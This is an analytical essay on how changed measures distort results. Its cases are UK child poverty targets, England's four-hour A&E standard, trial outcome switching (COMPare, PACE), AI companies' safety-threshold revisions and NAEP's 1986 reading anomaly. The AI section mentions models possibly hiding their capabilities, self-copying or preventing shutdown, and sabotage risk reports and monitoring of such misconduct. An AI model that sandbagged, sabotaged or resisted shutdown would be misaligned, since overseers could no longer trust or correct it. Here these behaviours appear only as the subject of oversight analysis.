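In January 2016 the House of Lords voted by 290 to 198 to make the government continue reporting on income, as Church in Parliament's *Welfare Reform Bill* (2016) records. The Commons rejected the amendment. The government then offered, as a compromise, to publish the four income measures every year but not present a report on them to Parliament. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Welfare Reform and Work Bill Debate* (2016) that a report would encourage governments "to take the wrong action", such as giving poor families more money.

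Because of this duty, anyone can still compare child poverty with the abandoned targets. The relative rate is 21 per cent, with a margin of error from 17 to 24 per cent, so even the lowest plausible figure is well above the 10 per cent target. Results on the replacement measure have been no better. About 1.2 million children lived in long-term workless households in 2024, according to Healthcare Management's *Children in long-term workless households reaches nine-year high*.

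Published figures can stop being comparable when the method behind them changes. In March 2026 the department began using benefit records to correct families' survey answers, because many people under-report their benefits. Clegg (2026), in *A clearer picture of household incomes*, explains that this lowered the number of children in relative poverty after housing costs in 2023–24 from 4.5 million to 4.0 million, though no family's income had changed. A further correction, because the survey includes too few benefit claimants, may raise the number again.

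The department also moved the base year for absolute poverty from 2010–11 to 2024–25, which the Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016 permits. The absolute and relative rates for 2024–25 are therefore identical by definition, and the new figure doesn't show whether the country would have met the 2010 target.

Income has since become central to policy again. The UK Government's ten-year strategy, *Our Children, Our Future* (2026), has two headline measures: relative low income after housing costs, and "deep material poverty", which means that a family can't afford four or more of 13 essential items. In 2024–25, 4.0 million children were poor by the first measure and 1.9 million by the second. The government projects that the first number will fall to 3.6 million by 2029–30, but it has set no legal target.

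Scotland's parliament responded to the repeal by passing four income targets in 2017, with a deadline of 2030. Poverty Alliance's *Tackling Child Poverty* (2026) reports that the country is not on track to meet them. The Scottish government itself projects that 18 per cent of children will be in relative poverty in 2030–31, against a target of under 10 per cent, according to Future Economy Scotland's *Response to Programme for Government poverty policies* (2026). Keeping a target doesn't ensure that a government will meet it, but Scottish ministers, unlike British ministers, have to explain the gap.

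### The four-hour standard in emergency departments

Since 2004, hospitals in England have had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98 per cent until 2010, when ministers lowered it to 95 per cent. Pulse (2021), a magazine for family doctors, reports that England as a whole last reached 95 per cent in July 2015.

Three years into that failure, the National Health Service began a doctor-led review of its waiting-time standards. The 2019 interim report said the standard gave only "limited insight into patient care", according to Healthcare Leader. The final proposals, in NHS England's *Transformation of urgent and emergency care* (2020), would have replaced it with measures covering the whole emergency service, including telephone advice, ambulances and the average time patients spend in the emergency department.

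#### Did the target distort care?

A pass-or-fail limit doesn't measure how long patients wait on either side of it. Suppose one hospital sends 95 of its 100 patients home or to a ward after 3 hours 50 minutes and leaves the other five waiting for 14 hours. It meets the standard with an average wait of about 4 hours 20 minutes. Another hospital sends 80 of its 100 patients home or to a ward after two hours and the other 20 after four and a half. It misses the standard by a wide margin, even though its average wait is two and a half hours.

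The King's Fund, a health research charity, describes the target's "powerful effect" on how departments treat patients. For years, many patients left the department in the last few minutes before the deadline. Some of them probably didn't need a bed and went to a ward only because time was running out.

But patients were already leaving in that pattern when hospitals were meeting the standard, so this flaw may justify a better measure but can't explain why performance later fell.

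#### Did it shorten waits?

The evidence that the target helped is fairly strong. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) found that waiting times improved greatly in the target's early years. They also looked for several kinds of harm, such as worse patient care or resources taken from other parts of the hospital, and found no sign of them.

Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later studied patient records from 2011 to 2013. They estimated how waiting times would have been distributed without the four-hour deadline by drawing a smooth curve through the times far from four hours. Comparing this curve with the actual times suggested that the target had shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients, which cost money, but deaths among affected patients fell by about 14 per cent. Patients who were more likely to benefit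 from speed gained most, so the economists attributed the fall in deaths more to shorter waits than to extra admissions. Their result depends on the curve being right, since nobody could observe the same hospitals without a target.

NHS England accepted part of this. Its *Clinically led review of urgent and emergency care standards* (2021) refers to "clear evidence" that the target improved care when it was new, but argues that it covers only one part of a service that has become more complex. In *The clinically led review of NHS access standards in England*, written for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), Henderson and Boyle (2021) said the standard had stopped driving improvement. Both claims can be true, because a target can lead hospitals to organise themselves better but can't supply beds once the wards are full.

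#### Why ministers kept it

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM, 2021) was open to new measures but worried that losing the old one would take pressure off hospitals, which might "take their foot off the gas" without a clear performance framework. It also asked for more capacity alongside any new measures. A set of ten indicators also makes failure harder to see, because a hospital will usually do well on some of them.

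Fourteen hospital trusts began testing the new measures in May 2019 and did not report four-hour results again until 2023. The national figure left them out for those four years, and the public couldn't see whether waits at those hospitals had got longer under the proposed system.

Ministers eventually dropped the plan and told the NHS to hold hospitals to the four-hour standard and a limit on 12-hour waits, according to HSJ's *Ministers ditch NHS England’s A&E target review*. But they did not insist on 95 per cent. NHS England set an interim goal of 76 per cent for March 2024, and hospitals reached about 74 per cent. The goal for March 2025 was 78 per cent, and they reached 75 per cent. NHS England then kept the goal at 78 per cent for March 2026 and set goals of 82 per cent for March 2027 and 85 per cent for March 2029.

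This is a lower pass mark, like those some American states have adopted for reading, but it conceals much less. The clock still starts and stops at the same points, and 95 per cent remains the formal standard. A hospital that reaches 82 per cent has met its interim goal, but anyone can see that it is 13 points below the level hospitals were reaching before 2015.

### Outcomes that change between plan and publication

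Medical researchers can change a target with much less public attention than the argument over England's four-hour standard received. Before a clinical trial begins, they are supposed to register its outcomes, the results by which they will judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year or scores on a pain scale. Reporting different outcomes later without saying so is called outcome switching.

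Switching outcomes matters because some results look good by chance. Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Researchers who can choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the results can make a failed trial look successful.

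In Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, the drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the original plan. The researchers also tested at least 19 other outcomes, found a benefit on four, and published a paper in 2001 that presented the drug as effective.

Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford set up the COMPare project to find out how common outcome switching was in the best journals. For six weeks from October 2015, they checked every trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* against its original plan. Only 9 of the 67 trials reported their outcomes properly. The others left out 354 planned outcomes between them and added 357 new ones without saying they were new. Overall, the trials correctly reported 76 per cent of main outcomes and 55 per cent of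 secondary ones.

#### How the journals replied

All five journals endorse CONSORT, a set of guidelines that lets researchers change outcomes if they report and explain the change. COMPare sent a correction letter about each of the 58 faulty papers. The journals published 23 of them, after a typical delay of about three months. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

The editors of *Annals* did publish letters but warned readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate guide to the quality of trial reports. They objected that the project used the first registry entry as its standard when it couldn't find a public pre-trial protocol, the full document setting out how a trial will run. Early registry entries can be vague or out of date, and COMPare ignored later amendments. The objection applies to many of the trials, because only 29 of the 67 had such a protocol.

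An amendment made before anyone has seen the results can be proper, so COMPare's count can't show how many researchers were hiding something. Some may have been saving an outcome for a second paper. But Goldacre's team was checking whether the changes were disclosed in the papers, and even a justified change should be reported. The team could count the changes only because the original plans were dated, which is also why registering a trial in advance is useful.

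### Recovery in the PACE trial

A change that researchers disclose can also alter a conclusion. The PACE trial compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, an illness that causes lasting exhaustion, in 641 British patients. All could see a specialist doctor, and three of the four groups also received a therapy. One group received cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to change how patients think about and respond to their symptoms. Another received graded exercise, which increases activity step by step, and the third received pacing, which teaches patients to stay within their limits.

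The protocol, published in 2007, defined recovery by four criteria. Peter White and colleagues had loosened all four by the time they reported recovery rates in 2013.

| Part of the definition | Protocol, 2007 | Paper, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function (0–100, higher is better) | At least 85 | At least 60 |
| Fatigue (lower is better) | At most 3 out of 11 | At most 18 out of 33, with different scoring |
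| Patient's own rating of change | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets the trial's own definition |

#### Ill enough to enter, well enough to recover

Patients could enter the trial with a physical function score of 65 or less, and the new threshold for recovery was 60. A patient could therefore join at 65, get worse, finish at 60 and still meet the recovery threshold for physical function.

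The fatigue scores overlapped too. The questionnaire has 11 questions with four possible answers each. The original method scored the answers 0, 0, 1 and 1, and patients needed at least 6 points to enter. The new method scored them 0, 1, 2 and 3. A patient who gave the third answer to nine questions and the first answer to the other two would score 18 by the new method, just within the recovered range, but 9 by the original method, well above the 6 needed to enter. Nobody with a new score of 18 could have an old score below 4, so all such patients would have failed the protocol's test.

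About 13 per cent of the patients were already within the recovered range on at least one of the two scales when they joined. That alone did not qualify them as fully recovered, because they also had to feel much better and no longer meet the trial's definition of the illness. But passing a threshold is weak evidence of recovery if ill people can pass it before treatment.

The figure of 60 came from a survey of the general population, in which the average score was 84 and the standard deviation 24. White and colleagues counted a score as normal if it was no more than one standard deviation below the average. That rule suits a bell curve, but these scores can't follow one, because the highest possible score is only two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average. Most people score near the top of the scale, while a minority who are old or ill pull the average down and widen the spread.

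#### Recovery rates under both definitions

A patient, Alem Matthees, asked Queen Mary University of London for the data needed to apply the original definition. The university refused, but in 2016 a tribunal ordered it to release the data. Carolyn Wilshire, Matthees and colleagues published the results the following year.

| Treatment | Recovered, 2013 definition | Recovered, protocol definition |
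|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 22% | 7% |
| Graded exercise | 22% | 4% |
| Pacing | 8% | 2% |
| Specialist care alone | 7% | 3% |

With about 160 patients in each group, 7 per cent is roughly 11 people and 3 per cent is 5. A difference of six people could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 22 and 7 per cent under the revised definition almost certainly isn't. So only the revised definition supported a claim that the two therapies helped people recover.

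#### The investigators' defence

The investigators replied that medicine has no agreed definition of recovery from this illness, and that their revised rates fitted earlier studies and clinical experience. They had described the changes in the 2013 paper and said they had decided on them before analysing recovery. They also thought the original threshold of 85 was too strict, because about half of working-age people would fall below it.

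That last claim seems to treat the average score as the median. Wilshire and colleagues pointed out that most people of working age score above 85. The timing is also less reassuring than it sounds, because patients and therapists knew who was getting which treatment, and the investigators had published the main results for fatigue and physical function in 2011, two years before the recovery paper. Even if they hadn't yet calculated recovery rates, they knew how the groups had scored on two of the four parts of the recovery definition.

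The investigators have a stronger case on improvement, a less demanding outcome than recovery. When they applied the protocol's original definition of improvement in 2016, about 20 per cent of patients improved with each of the two therapies, compared with 10 per cent with specialist care alone. The benefit therefore did not depend entirely on the new definitions, though the improvement rates were much lower than the roughly 60 per cent first reported under a looser standard. The result also relied on patients' own ratings, which may be generous when people know they are getting a treatment their therapist believes in.

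The reanalysis shows that the reported recovery rate of more than a fifth depended on the change of definition. Outsiders had to wait three years and win a legal case to find this out. The reanalysis doesn't prove that the therapies never help anyone recover, because recovery was so rare under the original definition that the trial could have missed a modest effect.

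## Changes to the danger thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

In the PACE trial, a looser threshold made more patients count as recovered. AI companies' safety policies also set thresholds, but for when a model counts as dangerous. Each policy lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and describes how the company will judge whether a model has them and which safeguards it must then apply. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Each company writes its own policy, decides whether its models have crossed a threshold, and can change the threshold.

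An AI company has a reason to raise its danger thresholds, much as a school system that wants better-looking results has a reason to lower its pass mark. A model that stays below the thresholds needs fewer safeguards.

### When tests can no longer rule out danger

Many tests for dangerous capabilities are designed to rule a capability out. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. It can't test this directly, so it asks the model easier questions about laboratory work. A model that fails them almost certainly couldn't guide the whole process, but one that passes might or might not be able to. Once every new model passes, the test is saturated, and the company no longer has this evidence that its models are safe, though it still has no proof that they are dangerous.

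Low scores can mislead too. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best work, such as letting it reason step by step. A model might also hide what it can do, and OpenAI added this possibility to its list of research topics in 2025.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it added that ruling out the capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

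The judgement came largely from a staff survey. According to the model's system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a release, most of the automated tests were saturated. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their views are useful because people who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that tests miss, but 16 people is a small sample. If one in six of the company's researchers had disagreed, a random 16 would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. The employees also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they could report only on uses somebody had already tried.

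Another response is to apply stricter safeguards without first determining whether the model needs them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the stricter protections it calls ASL-3. This approach reduces the harm if the model proves dangerous, but it works only if the company has the next set of safeguards ready.

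Anthropic did something similar for its AI R&D-4 threshold. Past that threshold, its policy required a written case identifying the main risks from models that pursue goals their developers never intended, and explaining how the company had reduced them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and judged the risk very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic then promised such reports for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold.

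Harder tests can show that a danger is real. OpenAI suspected that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, ran further evaluations, and confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Harder tests are less useful for proving that a model is safe, because a model that fails to carry out such attacks in a test may only have lacked the right tools or enough attempts.

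### What the companies changed

A threshold needs correcting if harmless models cross it or dangerous ones don't. A company is relaxing a threshold, rather than correcting it, when the threshold still tracks the danger but the company no longer wants the burden of doing what it promised to do once a model crossed it. Company documents and press reports record these changes.

| Date and company | Before | After | Nearest release or assessment |
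|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025, OpenAI | No release above "medium risk" | "High" models allowed with safeguards | One day before o3 |
| 14 May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard leaves out "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| 24 February 2026, Anthropic | A commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone | Two weeks after its ruling on Claude Opus 4.6 |
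| 26 May 2026, Anthropic | AI that can "significantly help" make novel weapons | AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Seven weeks before the cut-off for its August risk report |
| 8 July 2026, Anthropic | Unclear whether AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress counts | It doesn't count | One week before the same cut-off |

#### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

OpenAI said its April 2025 update would set clearer criteria and focus on the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk and added research categories for risks such as a model copying itself or preventing people from shutting it down.

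Dropping the "medium" limit matters less than it seems. The limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if it had contained them. Under the new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model at the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development. A critique on an online forum, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for misuse risks. Without a stated level of assurance, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has met its rule.

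The update also removed a category OpenAI had tracked, the risk that models could manipulate people on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would now handle this risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and watching for violations. The change moves the check from before release to after. Terms of service also apply to customers, so they don't cover a model that manipulates people without a customer asking it to.

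Fortune also reports that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This provision is unrelated to measuring the model's capabilities. The model is just as dangerous either way, but releasing it adds less to the total danger if a similar one is already available.

The framework had its first test at the highest level in 2026. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra approached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, and that new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the existing threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The company thus applied the old limit and accepted the duties that came with it, although announcing a rewrite just before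 a model reaches a limit invites suspicion.

#### Insiders who could steal a model

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include security against model theft. After the May 2025 change, this security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting alone. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the weapons risk comes mainly from large numbers of people using a model without its filters. The company thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the filters for any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal a model would make little difference to the risk.

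This is an argument about risk, so the change could be a correction. But the argument is incomplete, because a single thief could publish a stolen model and give large numbers of people that access. The timing also counts against the change being a correction, since Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it first had to meet it, and the reason it gave would have been just as good months earlier. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the wider standard, so we can't tell whether it corrected the standard or narrowed it for convenience.

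#### The promise to pause

The largest change was Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The research institute GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the first.

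Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

None of this implies that the old thresholds measured danger badly. Anthropic dropped the duty because of the harm it expected from keeping it, which included a less safe world as well as lost business. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company therefore dropped the duty before ever having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

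Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon develop a comparably capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case the rewrite was designed for. The company has since clarified that it may still pause in any circumstances, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

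In return, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. This strengthens the old duty to make a written case about misaligned models, which applied only once a model crossed a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite mainly as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new approach inside the company, replies that the mistake was making such specific commitments. Both points can hold, since abandoning an unwise promise can still make a company's next promise less believable.

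#### Help with new weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones, which could be worse than any that exist. It raised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company acknowledges in its August risk report that its models may significantly help the people it worries about, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the threshold as it was previously worded.

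Anthropic says it changed the threshold because the new wording "better track[s] the threat model of concern". The current policy describes a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. If a shortage of such people prevents new weapons, a model that only saves the team some research time may not matter much, and "significantly help" was too vague to distinguish it from a model that replaces a specialist. But the new threshold misses models that could make a team much more likely to succeed without replacing its missing expert, for example by halving the time the expert needs or letting a less distinguished one do the job.

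It would be easier to believe that the change was a correction if Anthropic had kept the old threshold as an early warning and added the new one above it. The ASL-3 protections against known weapons still apply to its models, but the higher threshold postpones the plan to extend those protections to more kinds of request and to recommend to governments how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

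### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for greatly accelerating AI progress. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy defined the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic dropped the lower level two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out that a model had reached it.

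In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in what AI can do, not twice the output of its researchers. The difference matters because research also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' output needn't double progress. This was a real correction, since readers applying the February wording in good faith could have reached different answers.

Under the current policy, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that pace,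 two years of growth would fit into one, and the combined effect would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The July revision specified that, to cross the threshold, the pace of AI progress must be double both the previous record and what it would have been without AI tools. Suppose progress has never exceeded 10 units a year, would have slowed to 5 this year without AI tools, and reaches 11 with them. That is more than double the pace without AI tools but only 10 per cent above the record, so Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that other causes of slowdown may go on cancelling out the acceleration from AI, so there is no reason in such a case to expect the runaway improvement that the threshold is meant to detect.

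That is a sensible definition of runaway improvement, but the threshold also governs other safeguards. Once it is crossed, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for sabotage and other misconduct by people or models. The need for this monitoring depends on how much of the work AI does without close human attention. In the example, the threshold isn't crossed even though AI tools account for more than half of the year's progress.

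#### A close call

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. The company's clearest tests of research ability were saturated, so it relied on trends and other signs of how much faster its research had become. It concluded that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of the report. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that the private figures imply a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at a factor of two.

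Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The researchers also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from more staff or computing power, and Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the speed-up in 2025.

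On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one statement concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Relying on forecasts also makes sense for this kind of danger, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards.

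The announcement counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had defined the threshold so that it would never have to admit crossing it. But crossing it also has milder consequences than it would have had before February, when the company would have had to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. It isn't clear which duties now apply. For example, the policy requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports when they cover a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic has not named such a model. The company says it is still working out the implications.

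### What outside reviewers and critics found

When tests no longer rule out danger, readers depend on the quality of the company's argument, which outside reviewers can check. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

In October the organisation reviewed a different part of the August report, on whether models with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods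 would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities becomes weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes. The whole argument then has the same problem as a saturated test. The review was also limited because its writers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic made no redactions and the writers changed none of their conclusions.

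METR had much more access for its later study of automated research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors progress faster. If so, publishing it might increase the danger that the threshold is about. The redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement on the question where the numbers are closest to the threshold.

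Other critics reject the company's claim to be careful. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and is not a safe AI company. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the campaign, whose organisers cite the February decision on pausing. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

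"Weakened" is a fair description of the February decision, but "quietly" is not, because Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite in a public post and its policy ends with a changelog going back to 2023. "Quietly" better describes two later episodes. In the changelog entry for May 2026, Anthropic didn't mention that the revised weapons threshold was harder to cross. In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold for automated research, but Zinner found no announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page, only its share-sale filing.

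## Keeping old and new results comparable

When Anthropic rewords a threshold, readers can compare the old and new wording directly. Test scores are harder to compare, because changing the test can lower the average even if the people taking it are as able as before.

A test has to keep up with its subject and with better testing methods, but measuring change requires keeping the test the same. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, calls this a basic dilemma for NAEP, the low-stakes national assessment. According to Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, NAEP's first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds, from 1970, included calculating with a slide rule. A test that still covered slide rules would consistently measure a skill that hardly anyone needs.

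### The 1986 reading anomaly

In 1983 Educational Testing Service (ETS), a testing company, took over running NAEP and began to redesign it. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists further changes for the 1986 round, including redefined age groups and a single testing period instead of three spread over the school year.

The 1986 NAEP reading results made little sense. Compared with 1984, scores had dropped sharply for 17-year-olds and less for 9-year-olds, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, said that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem" (Rothman, 1988, in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Scores in the other subjects looked normal, and test publishers and state testing offices told officials they had not seen a similar decline.

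Those were good reasons for doubt, but they didn't explain what had gone wrong. Investigators considered the sampling, the statistics, the types of question and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day when pupils were taking the test. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that changes in the assessment had lowered the scores, but they couldn't estimate by how much from the existing data.

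The US Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most of them blamed changes to the test. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had to answer more questions about their backgrounds. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, which suggested that the changes had hurt weak readers most. The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been too high, because tougher graduation rules could have led more weak pupils to drop out before the test.

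The earlier date can't explain much of the drop. The National Academies' *Environment for Embedding* estimates that testing three months earlier or later could move a state's fourth-grade reading average by up to 16 NAEP points. At that rate, testing 22 days earlier would lower the average by about 4 points. The effect should be smaller for 17-year-olds, whose reading improves more slowly, yet their scores fell the most.

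#### Jeanne Chall's dissent

Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, was on the panel but disagreed with its conclusion. She argued in a separate paper that the declines were real and came from changes in teaching. For example, schools had moved away from phonics in the early grades, which might have harmed the weakest 9-year-olds.

The wider gap between strong and weak readers fitted her explanation as well as the panel's. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to produce such a drop in two years. The pattern by age was also hard to explain by phonics, since the 17-year-olds had learned to read about a decade earlier and the 13-year-olds' scores had not declined.

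Haertel also saw a danger in the panel's own position. If people look for another explanation whenever NAEP produces a surprising result, he said, the assessment isn't doing much good. NAEP needed a way to check whether bad results were accurate.

### How a bridge study works

In a bridge study, researchers give the old and new versions of a test to comparable groups at the same time. If they assign pupils at random, the groups should read equally well, so any difference in their averages beyond chance comes from the change in the test.

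Here is a hypothetical example.

| When | Version of the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | Old | 280 |
| Year two | New | 272 |
| Year two, bridge sample | Old | 279 |

Pupils in year two scored 279 on the old version, only 1 point below the pupils of year one. Without the bridge sample, reading would appear to have fallen by 8 points, because year-two scores were 7 points lower on the new version than on the old one. To continue the old trend, the testing agency can add 7 points to scores on the new version. An average of 275 in year three would count as 282.

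The correction has its own margin of error. The old version usually goes to a smaller sample, so suppose the year-one average has a standard error of 0.9 points and the bridge average one of 1.5. The standard error of the 1-point fall is then √(0.9² + 1.5²), or about 1.75, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 3.4 points, so the true change in reading could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2.

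Adding the same number to every score also assumes that the new version lowers everyone's score by the same amount. If it lowers weak readers' scores by 12 points and strong readers' scores by 2, the average loss is still 7. Adding 7 to each score would leave weak readers 5 points too low and strong readers 5 points too high. The average would be right, but the gap between the groups would be 10 points too wide.

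According to *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022), NAEP's bridge studies usually have a third group of pupils who answer a mixture of old and new questions. This lets statisticians put both kinds of question on one scale. They then check whether the two versions of the test are similarly difficult and reliable, and whether they give similar results for the main groups of pupils.

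Linking means putting scores from different tests on one scale. Equating is a stricter form, for versions so alike in content and difficulty that it shouldn't matter which one a pupil takes. Many tests are too different even for a looser link. The National Research Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999) cites an earlier Council study that concluded that American state and commercial tests were too diverse to link meaningfully to a single scale.

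### What the 1988 bridge study found

In 1988 NAEP gave samples of pupils the 1984 and 1986 versions of the reading test. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results and found that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988 (Rothman, 1990, in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*). In this analysis, the large falls mostly disappeared, and so did the 13-year-olds' apparent improvement.

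The most likely cause was that ETS had reused questions from 1984 in a different context. A question tends to be harder at the end of a long test, when pupils are tired, and the surrounding questions can also make it easier or harder.

ETS's scoring method, item response theory, made such changes easy to mistake for changes in reading. It adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question, so a testing agency can replace some questions and still report scores on the same scale, provided the repeated questions stay equally difficult. If a repeated question moves to a harder position and fewer pupils get it right, the extra mistakes look like worse reading. In Golembiewski's terms, ETS had a beta change that looked like an alpha change.

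Zwick, Beaton and colleagues concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," a line testing specialists still quote. They also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-range trends only after including them in two consecutive assessments.

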